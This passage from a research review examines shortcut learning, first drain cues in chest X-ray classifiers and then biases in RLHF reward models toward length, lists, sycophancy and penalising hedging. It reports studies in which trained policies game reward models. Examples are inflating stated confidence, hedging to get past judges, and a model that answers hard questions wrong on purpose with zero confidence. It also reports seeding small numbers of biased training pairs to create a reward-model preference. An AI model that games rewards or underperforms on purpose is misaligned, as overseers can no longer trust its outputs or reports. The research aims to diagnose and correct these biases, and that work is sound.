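### Does labelling the drain remove the reason to use it?

Seah and colleagues attribute the result to the training labels. They argue that networks come to rely on drains partly because the labels don't distinguish a drain from a pneumothorax, and that a network trained to report both will learn them separately. Their one piece of evidence, which they call circumstantial, is that patients who were not upright had the largest drop, from 0.981 to 0.968, and were the only subgroup tested without its own label during training. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down, so the drop might have happened even with a label.

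The loss function only partly supports the explanation. A network with 124 outputs normally has a separate cross-entropy term for each one. If most training patients with a drain also have a pneumothorax, using the drain to predict pneumothorax still lowers the pneumothorax term, whether or not another output reports the drain. Extra labels may still help a network learn the edge of a collapsed lung as a feature in its own right. Testing this would require training the same network on the same images with and without the drain labels, but Seah and colleagues tested only the finished product.

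Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, explain why the incentive to use the drain is so persistent. They trained a standard network on Stanford images in which 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 25% of the other patients did. With equal numbers of patients in the two groups, the chance of pneumothorax is 75% for a patient with a drain and 25% for one without. A network whose probabilities match the training data must start from these different rates, so ordinary training rewards it for using the drain.

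The network's AUC was 0.995 when only the sick patients had drains. It fell to 0.23, far worse than guessing, when only the healthy patients had them, because the network usually rated a healthy patient with a drain as more likely to have a collapsed lung than a sick patient without one.

They then adjusted the scores so that both groups started from the same rate of pneumothorax. The simplest version of this correction uses a common rate of 50%. It multiplies the odds for a patient without a drain by three and divides the odds for a patient with one by three. Suppose an undrained patient with a pneumothorax scores 0.4 and a drained patient without one scores 0.6. Their odds are 2 to 3 and 3 to 2. The correction changes these to 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, which gives scores of 0.67 and 0.33, so the patient with the pneumothorax now ranks higher.

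A version of this correction fitted to separate validation images gave an AUC of 0.73 on both comparisons. The network wasn't retrained, so it must have already learned signs of the disease, but the drain had outweighed them in the final score. The test set had only 100 images, although the team repeated the training ten times. The correction also requires someone to have suspected the drain and to know whether each new patient has one, which a hospital can easily find out.

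Rueckel and colleagues tried a remedy that avoids the second requirement. They trained a detector on images in which annotators had outlined the pneumothorax, so the training data showed where the disease was as well as whether it was present. An earlier version, with outlines for about half of its positive cases, had an AUC of 0.77 for patients with a tube and 0.60 for those without. The final version, with outlines for all of them, scored 0.89 and 0.83, which reduced the gap from 0.17 to 0.06. The final version also used images from more hospitals and dropped the positive labels that a program had extracted from reports, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

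### Drains in newer models

Researchers can now check for this shortcut without a radiologist labelling every image. For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two people with no medical background labelled drains in 3,543 NIH images and several types of tube in 1,011 images from a Spanish dataset. A drain detector trained on the NIH labels reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 against a radiologist's labels. Recognising a tube is evidently much easier than diagnosing a disease. But the NIH labels cover only patients with a pneumothorax, and a proper test also requires drain labels for the other patients.

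Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, trained a drain detector on those labels and ran it on the remaining images. They then used its output to test six models that had learned by matching X-rays to the text of radiology reports. Five detected pneumothorax better in images with drains than in images without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-based score where random guessing gives 0 and a perfect model gets 1. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, was no better than guessing at pneumothorax on another dataset, so it had little performance to lose when drains were absent.

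*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) examined one of the five, MedCLIP, more closely. The team left MedCLIP's image network unchanged and attached 17 linear probes, simple classifiers that each read the activations at one depth of the network. They trained the probes to detect pneumothorax on ordinary NIH images, without exaggerating its link to drains. The final probe had an AUC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without.

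This gap of 0.028 is far smaller than the 2020 gap, but the two are not directly comparable. Pedersen and colleagues split both the healthy and the sick patients by whether they had a drain. If each AUC compares patients with the same drain status, the drain can't help the model rank them, so even a model that relies heavily on the drain could show a small gap.

The probes' average confidence, measured as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, stayed low for all groups through the first 13 of the network's 16 blocks. After that, it rose most for patients with a pneumothorax, and among patients without one it was higher for those with a drain. This pattern fits a drain shortcut, because earlier work with artificial shortcuts found that small, localised cues take effect late in a network. But it doesn't establish one, because higher confidence for patients who had a drain but no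 pneumothorax could reflect either false positives or firmer correct negatives.

The drain labels were unreliable. The team looked at five unusual images and found a visible drain in three that the automatic detector had labelled as having none. Five hand-picked images can't give an error rate, but the detector's totals also look doubtful. It had learned only from patients with a pneumothorax, and it found drains in 46% of the NIH test images without a pneumothorax, compared with 13% among the bedridden patients in Munich. Missed drains and false detections both mix up the images with and without drains, which tends to shrink any measured difference between the two groups, so the model may rely on drains more than the measured gap suggests.

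## Do reward models favour length and formatting for their own sake?

Reward models have often scored longer answers higher, but it is difficult to work out how much of this is a shortcut. Researchers could measure the influence of a chest drain by comparing patients with and without one. Comparing long and short answers is less informative, because longer answers usually have more in them.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) made an early case that reward models favour length mostly for its own sake. Other teams had noticed that language models write longer answers after RLHF, but had largely blamed the reinforcement-learning algorithm. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs, drawn from human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, upvotes on a technical forum, and automatically generated dialogue. The preferred answer was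 the longer one in only 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs respectively. Yet when a language model wrote eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

To find out how a slight imbalance became a strong preference, the team tracked each reward model's confidence on its own training pairs. Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so the model had learned little from them. When the model was confident, it had usually picked the longer answer, whether or not the label agreed. Length seems to have been one of the few easily learned patterns in the data.

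Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the correlation with length for the open-ended questions (−0.13). But accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Before balancing, the reward model had apparently learned little besides length, though balancing also left less data to train on. For the dialogue data, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

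The team then trained language models against the original reward models. On the open-ended questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To separate the effect of length from everything else, the team sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained for the open-ended questions, compared with 27% for the dialogue data and 53% for the forum data, where answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

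A further experiment replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. LLM judges preferred the resulting answers to the untrained model's 56% of the time on the open-ended questions, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did one point better than the learned one.

LLM judges may favour longer answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model gave even longer answers on the open-ended questions (141 tokens, against 118 with the length-only reward), yet these won only 48% of the time. Training for length had therefore changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by writing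 more descriptively. If so, the answers gained both length and content even though the reward measured only length, which makes the two very hard to separate afterwards.

### Why a correlation proves little

A correlation of 0.72 could arise because the reward model adds points for length, or because the longer answers contained more of what it is supposed to reward. The usual way to measure a preference is to take the average reward of answers with a feature and subtract the average reward of answers without it, which can't distinguish these explanations. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of testing whether a reward model rewards positive sentiment, using data in which the negative answers also have more typos. The subtraction measures the effects of both, so it can show a large effect of sentiment even when sentiment doesn't change the reward.

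Pooling answers to different prompts makes the correlation between length and reward more misleading, just as pooling two hospitals' patients did. Some prompts call for long answers, and those answers may also score well, but answers to different prompts never compete with each other. Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of 512 prompts with five reward models. The average absolute correlation was 0.32 when they pooled all the answers and 0.10 when they compared only answers to the same prompt.

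Two answers to the same prompt can still differ in content. The cleanest remedy is to use a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one answer, edited to differ in only one feature as far as possible. If the reward changes and the edit changed nothing else, that feature must be responsible.

### Rewriting twice

It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. Language models can produce thousands of edited answers cheaply, but they tend to make other corrections too. In Reber and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when told to change only the chosen feature. The difference in reward between the original and the rewrite therefore partly reflects better spelling.

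Their solution, called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), is to rewrite twice:

1. Take an answer without the feature, and have a language model add the feature and change nothing else.
2. Have the same model take the feature out again.
3. Subtract the reward of the second rewrite from the reward of the first, and ignore the original.

For an answer *y* and reward *r*, the estimated effect is

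$$r(\text{add}(y)) - r(\text{remove}(\text{add}(y))).$$

If an answer already has the feature, the procedure reverses the order. It removes the feature, adds it back, and subtracts the first rewrite's reward from the second's. The rewriting model produced both texts, so both have corrected spelling, and the effect of that correction on the reward cancels out. The procedure then averages the differences over many answers.

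To check this, the team needed a feature whose effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model, and added typos only to reviews that start with one. One such review, typos included, had a reward of −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to start with a consonant, and the same when rewritten again to start with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the reward by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the dataset, the false effect estimated by the simpler methods grew as the team added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

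The estimated effect of length is much smaller when two rewrites are compared than when an original is compared with its rewrite. Reber and colleagues published eight randomly chosen examples from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, with rewards for the original and both rewrites. The reward for one rambling lower-case answer about the history of shooting games rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o made it longer, but fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it, so most of the rise came from tidying the text rather than lengthening it. Across the eight examples, comparing originals with first rewrites gives an average length effect of about 0.019, while comparing the two rewrites gives about 0.002. Eight examples are too few to settle the size of the effect, but the full results point the same way. The team concluded that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive measurement.

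That conclusion depends on two assumptions. The rewriting model's unintended changes must be the same whether it is adding or removing the feature, and they must affect the reward by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Typo correction fits both assumptions quite well. Length fits them less well, because a model told to lengthen an answer has to add content. The estimate then includes the value of any useful detail and the penalty for any padding. These effects might even cancel out and give a near-zero result. RATE also compares only texts that a language model has polished, so its results may not hold for untidy human writing.

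### Editing findings into X-rays

Radiology now has its own version of the counterfactual pair. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *RoentMod*, a tool that takes a real chest X-ray and a short instruction, such as "right upper lobe mass", and produces the same patient's X-ray with that finding added. It combines an existing generator of artificial X-rays with a public image-editing model, without further training.

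The team used it to edit eight findings into each of 100 normal X-rays. Two radiologists read the 800 results without knowing the instructions. They judged 93% realistic, though the set contained no real images for comparison, which may have raised that figure. Six of the findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that were supposed to show them. The other two, emphysema and small nodules, appeared in only 76% and 70%, and the team dropped them.

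Next, the team ran four public classifiers on normal X-rays before and after the edits. In all four, adding one finding changed the scores for the others. In one, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The team takes this as evidence that the classifiers count any sign of illness toward every illness. Ordinary test sets can hide this shortcut because sick patients often have several findings.

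The evidence is weaker than it looks because RoentMod's test compares an original image with an edited one, so it also measures anything else that the editing changed. Reber and colleagues rewrote twice for the same reason. Some of the unintended changes were visible to radiologists, who saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs, where the two often occur together, but also in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show each of the other findings. A classifier that raised its score for an enlarged heart on those images was often correct. Other changes may be invisible to a radiologist, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the classifiers tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever finding the tool had added, which could mean that editing leaves a trace resembling fluid. A fairer baseline than the original image would have been one from which the tool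 had removed the finding again, or one it had processed with an instruction to add nothing.

Edited images can also serve as training data. The team trained a new classifier on 65,315 real X-rays and 136,000 artificial ones. Its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a similar classifier trained only on real images. These tests used held-out images from the same source and images from the Boston hospital whose X-rays had trained the generator. In external tests, the new classifier improved on five of six findings by 1% to 11%. However, each edited image had been given only one finding, and the classifier learned a new tendency to underestimate a finding when another was present.

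### Five features, with people as the yardstick

A counterfactual pair shows whether a reward model responds to a feature, but not whether it should, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people to judge the same pairs. They tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they followed RATE and had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it.

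Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public preference dataset, scored the pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid annotators judged the pairs for most features, but three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because those questions were about language-technology research.

The team calculated two figures for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the feature higher:

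$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(\text{with}_i) > r(\text{without}_i)\big].$$

Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. Writing $m_i = 1$ if the model prefers the version with the feature and $h_i = 1$ if the majority does, and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|.$$

The same preference rates can produce different levels of miscalibration, which is the share of pairs on which the reward model and people disagree. Suppose the model prefers the padded answer in six pairs out of ten, and people prefer it in three. If those three are among the model's six, the model and people disagree on three pairs, and miscalibration is 30%. If all three are among the other four, they disagree on nine pairs, and miscalibration is 90%.

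On average, the reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. This is poor evidence of a shortcut, because people preferred the structured version about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. The paper's appendix also prints the wrong instruction for removing structure, probably because of a copying error. The evidence for a length shortcut is stronger, because the reward models preferred the verbose version in 60.1% of pairs and people in only 33.7%. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the models did not favour jargon, but they did not penalise it as people did.

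Miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five features and was above 50%, the rate expected from a coin toss, for jargon and vagueness. The annotators also disagreed with each other, so some of the 39.4% is noise in the human judgements, and perfect agreement isn't a realistic target. Based on the team's agreement figures, individual annotators departed from the majority on about 22% of pairs, even though their own votes helped to form it. On length, they departed from it on 28% of pairs, and all three agreed on only about one pair in six. The reward models were still clearly worse than a typical annotator.

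The features were not perfectly separate either. In one published example, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one is a series of short points with labels such as "Data Utilization". A reward model that favours structure would score the vague answer higher whether or not it also favoured vagueness.

Three LLM judges had similar problems, and their bias towards sycophancy was worse. They chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

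The team traced the preferences to the training data, where annotators favoured lists (65.5%) and, less strongly, jargon (54.4%). They also measured how the amount of each feature correlated with which answer won in the edited pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 with the human labels and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so overall the models favoured features that people slightly disfavoured.

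An imbalance in the training labels explains some of these preferences better than others. A reward model trained on data that favour lists will plausibly favour lists. For length, though, the correlation in the training sample was close to the one in the edited pairs, where people tended to prefer the shorter version, so the imbalance doesn't easily explain why the models preferred the longer one.

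To correct the models, the team made new training pairs by taking existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, which stayed rejected. After further training on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

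| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are statistically clear. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models initially favoured the feature no more than people did, so training them to penalise it moved them away from human judgement. This was almost inevitable, because the feature marks the worse answer in the new pairs, and a model can learn that correlation as a shortcut too. RoentMod's classifier went wrong in a similar way after training on images with one finding each.

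### How few pairs can create a preference

That study found only a correlation between the training data and the preference. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested the link directly in *From Lists to Emojis* by putting a preference into the data. They started from a public collection of answers scored by GPT-4 and deleted every example that contained bold type or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were the same except that the preferred one used bold type or a list. They trained reward models on the mixture and tested them on 200 further pairs of this kind.

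Without any added pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. That rose to 71.5% when added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold type, making added pairs 0.7% of the data raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. The base collection had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs.

The percentages make reward models look easier to bias than they probably are. After the deletions, the rest of the data contained no lists, so the only evidence about lists came from the added pairs, which all favoured them. In an ordinary dataset, the added pairs would be mixed with thousands of others, some of which favour plain text. Still, real data can resemble the experiment when a format is rare. Zhang and colleagues examined one collection of 700,000 pairs in which only about 2% of answers used bold type,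 so a few hundred lopsided examples could matter.

Adding bold type is much easier than writing a better answer, and language models trained against the biased reward models used more bold type and more lists. The increase was larger when the reward model kept scoring the language model's new answers throughout training than when it scored only one batch at the start.

Correcting one preference can also leave another untouched or make it worse. The reward model OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases, including one towards length. Zhang and colleagues found that its preference for lists had grown from 68.5% to 84%. Reber and colleagues applied RATE to both models and found that the length bias had fallen less than the simpler measurement had suggested, and that OffsetBias may have started to penalise complexity.

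### Newer reward models that penalise length

Developers have since trained reward models on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues tested four recent models of this kind and a 2023 reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. Three of the recent models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and are built on different language models. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI.

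For each school mathematics problem in the length test, a language model wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. It then rewrote the correct solution much more verbosely, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose |
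|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model could not tell right from wrong when the solutions were about equally long, and appeared to do so only when the correct one was longer. The four recent models instead favoured shorter solutions. The Allen Institute's model chose the wrong solution 18.8% of the time when the correct one was concise and 43.8% of the time when it was verbose. A reader might reasonably prefer a shorter solution, but not when it is wrong and the longer one is correct.

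The experiment has the weakness that RATE was designed to avoid. The verbose solutions had an extra rewrite and the incorrect ones did not, so part of the penalty may be for errors or clumsy wording that the rewrite introduced. A verbose version of each incorrect solution would have helped to separate the effect of verbosity from the effect of rewriting. But the same rewritten solutions raised the DeBERTa model's score by 34 points, so the models at least responded to them in opposite ways.

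An ordinary correlation across all answers would have hidden the reversal. On RewardBench 2, a broad set of prompts and answers, that correlation between reward and length was still positive for all four recent models, at 0.27 to 0.47. Among answers to the same open-ended prompt, it was much weaker, at 0.07 to 0.13 for the Skywork models and −0.06 for the Allen Institute's. The 2023 experiments had found 0.55 to 0.72 with a similar measure, though on different prompts. These models, at least, have largely lost the strong general preference for length, and on mathematics they penalise it. They also penalise hedging, sometimes enough to score a wrong answer above a correct one.

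A reward model's preference can also depend on the kind of question. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested the Llama-based Skywork model on seven formatting features before using an automated method to search for unfamiliar ones. For each feature, they had a model rewrite each answer twice, once with the feature and once without it, so that both versions compared were rewrites. They repeated this with rewriting models from three companies to avoid mistaking one model's tendencies for the effect of the feature.

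Adding a list raised the reward by an average of 0.02, with a margin of error of 0.14, on 512 prompts drawn from a broad mixture, and by 2.30 on 64 prompts asking how to do an everyday task. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those differences give the version with the list a 50.5% and a 91% chance of being preferred, respectively. Bold type raised the reward by 0.39 on the broad mixture and 1.04 on the everyday tasks, while emojis lowered it on both.

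The average of 0.02 hides a group of cases in which the model behaves quite differently, just as a pneumonia detector's overall AUC does. If lists raise the reward on how-to questions but make no difference overall, they probably lower it on some other kinds. Wang and colleagues' result doesn't show that the model is wrong to favour lists in instructions, since someone following a recipe may well want numbered steps.

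## Do reward models penalise hedging?

A hedge is wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not entirely sure". It lowers a reader's trust in an answer, which helps if the answer is wrong and does harm if it is right. Unlike the value of a list, which depends on the question, the value of a hedge therefore depends on whether the answer is right, and a reward model often can't detect that.

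Hedging is easy to confuse with vagueness and refusal. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Canberra" is hedged, but it names a city the reader can check. "It's one of the inland cities" is vague, because it expresses no doubt but doesn't name a city. "I can't help with that" is a refusal. Bharadwaj and colleagues used pairs that tested vagueness, so their results don't show whether reward models penalise hedging.

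### How raters come to favour plain statements

People who know an answer usually state it plainly, so plain wording is evidence that an answer is correct. A rater who can't check the facts has some reason to rely on it.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how an answer's tone affects human ratings. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated each answer's quality, marked its errors and judged how assertive it was. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the team excluded refusals when comparing error rates.

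The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers had missed many factual errors, and had missed more in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, whereas the crowdworkers had reported more. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, although this could partly mean that good answers tend to sound assertive.

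*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) looked for the same preference in four public datasets that had been used to train the DeBERTa reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in the rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). The annotators therefore mildly preferred plain statements to both hedges and expressions of certainty, and hedges did worst.

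The reward model's preference was much stronger. The team gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by an answer that stopped before naming the city, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings gives the plain one a 99.7% chance of being preferred. A slight imbalance in the labels seems to have become a strong preference, as it did with length. But unfinished sentences are unusual input for a reward model, and the same model penalised hedging less when other researchers tested it on complete answers.

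Not all preference data favour answers with fewer hedges. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) counts hedge words in several sets of preference pairs. In one set, the chosen answers averaged 6.05 hedge words and the rejected ones 4.43. Most of that difference is due to the chosen answers being longer, since the rates per 100 tokens were 4.4 and 4.1. In two other sets, the rejected answers had very slightly more hedge words.

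If raters penalise hedging because they can't check the content, giving them the correct answer should remove the penalty. It did in a small test reported in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). Nine people with a reference answer judged whether answers were right, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. But they were asked only about correctness, and might still have preferred the plain answers.

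LLM judges given the same reference answers did penalise hedging. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged. For a small Llama 3 model, the figures were 95.0% and 47.8%, but GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. Some of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", come close to a refusal, which may explain part of the drop. These judges date from 2024, and the larger ones were generally less affected. Still, developers who use LLM judges to label preference pairs can pass a penalty for hedging on to the reward model, even when the judge is given the correct answer.

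### Wrong and direct against right and hedged

Fein and colleagues began by setting out how a reward model that is capable of judging a question ought to rank four kinds of answer:

$$r(\text{correct, direct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, direct}).$$

Hedging makes a correct answer worse and a wrong answer better, but any correct answer is better than any wrong one.

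The test of the ordering used multiple-choice questions from four datasets covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The direct version read "The answer is" and the hedged version read "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same option. These templates give a cleaner counterfactual pair than a rewritten answer, because only the hedge changes.

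All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. They also became less accurate at choosing the correct answer over a wrong one when only the correct answer was hedged. The paper's main text gives the average fall as 22.6%, but that figure is the mean of the percentage-point falls listed in its appendix. The table's averages weight the four datasets equally. Its first column of figures is the sum of the accuracy with a hedge and the published fall.

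| Reward model | Correct beats wrong, both direct | Correct beats wrong, only correct hedged | Fall (points) | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 50% | 40% | 9.4 | 34% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 59% | 28% | 30.6 | 5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 76% | 53% | 23.1 | 13% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 73% | 46% | 27.1 | 5% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 75% | 52% | 22.6 | 26% |

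Hedging the correct answer lowers the models' average accuracy by a third, from about 66% to 44%. On school mathematics, all five models preferred the direct wrong answer more often than the hedged correct one. The newer models penalise hedging more than the 2023 model does, so the work that reduced their preference for length did not fix this.

A reward model might be right to prefer directness when it can identify the correct answer, but the Llama-based Skywork model's preference barely depended on this. On general-knowledge questions, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked that answer first, and 98.6% of the time when it had ranked a wrong answer first.

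The Allen Institute's model favoured directness much less on PlausibleQA, a dataset whose wrong options are chosen to be believable, than on the other three datasets. On PlausibleQA, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer 84.6% of the time when it had ranked that answer first, but only 23.5% of the time when it hadn't. It also preferred hedged wrong answers to direct ones 62.6% of the time. The penalty for hedging therefore varies with the questions as well as the model.

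The experiment used a single hedge, which adds seven words to a very short answer. Four of these models penalise extra length on mathematics, so a little of the effect may come from the added words. Adding a neutral opening of the same length would have tested this. Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty by using a linear probe to edit the models' internal activations.

### Stated confidence

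A language model can also express uncertainty by attaching a confidence rating to its answer. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. They then correlated the preferred rating with whether the reward model had chosen the correct answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model, 0.27 for the Allen Institute's, 0.18 and 0.07 for the other two Skywork models, and 0.00 for DeBERTa. The preferred rating is therefore a poor guide to what the reward model can judge, but these correlations don't measure which rating it favours.

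Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested that directly in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They added a random confidence score, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10, to answers from RewardBench and explained the scale in the prompt. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether annotators had originally chosen or rejected the answer. The models also preferred the rejected answer much more often when it had the high score and the chosen answer had the low one.

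### What this does to the language model

Leng and colleagues next trained language models against a reward model with this bias. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. They write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their figures for Llama 3 8B are more mixed. When that model answered directly, its calibration error fell on four of six datasets.

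Much of this improvement came from better accuracy, and the model did not become less confident. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Adding the two gives an average confidence across the six datasets of about 94% before RLHF and 95% after.

In another run with the uncorrected reward model, some of the training prompts asked for a confidence score. The same calculation gives an average confidence of almost 100% for this run, and calibration was worse than before training on five of the six datasets. This run is the better evidence that a reward model passes its preference on to the policy, because the policy could earn reward simply by claiming more confidence.

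However, language models can become overconfident without a biased reward model. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its calibration error on six other datasets rose from 0.40 to 0.46, while its accuracy hardly changed. This reward does not depend on tone, but a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. An overconfident language model is therefore not proof that its reward model penalised hedging, and researchers have to test the reward model itself to find out.

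### Why no fixed penalty or bonus works

The metal token on an X-ray carries no information about the patient's lungs, so a good classifier should ignore it in every image. How a reward model should treat hedging depends on whether the answer is right, because it shouldn't penalise a hedge on a wrong answer or reward one on a right answer. If it ignored hedging altogether, the policy would have no reason to admit doubt.

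The right amount of hedging also depends on what the policy knows. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Canberra" is honest from a policy that gets such questions right 60% of the time, but misleading from one that gets them right 99% of the time. The reward model receives the same words from both. Readers also interpret hedges differently, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) assigns each phrase a spread of confidence levels instead of a single number.

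Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, studied a fixed bonus for abstention, where the model declares itself uncertain and gives no answer. The incentive is similar to that for hedging. Their training method compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of eight answers to the same question. Suppose an abstention earns 0.5, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. If the other seven answers are correct, the average is 0.94, so training discourages the abstention. If the other seven are wrong, the average is 0.06, so training strongly encourages it. In their experiments, a model that was good at mathematics almost never abstained, while a weaker one, given a bonus of 0.5 or more, came to abstain on everything.

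Policies can also exploit hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to write image captions and includes a safeguard against models hedging systematically to get past the judge. Each caption can contain a limited number of uncertain phrases without penalty, with a higher limit for longer captions. Each uncertain phrase beyond the limit cuts the reward by about 10%.

### Rewards that make honesty pay

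When a program can check whether an answer is right, the reward can depend on both correctness and stated confidence. Damani and colleagues had their model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and used the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the model's true chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is highest when it states *q* = *p*, and that maximum works out to *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and being honest about its chances. The reward needs no access to what the model knows, because dishonesty costs it points on average.

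With this reward, calibration error on the training task was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On the six other datasets, the error was 0.21 compared with 0.46, which is much better but still large.

Small changes to the formula can make it reward deliberate failure. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) doubled the Brier term. The best expected reward for an honest attempt is then *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so it is the better choice on hard questions. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer this way. On one question-answering dataset, its accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63%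 and 21% when only correctness was rewarded. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, its accuracy fell to almost zero. Some models in these experiments answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

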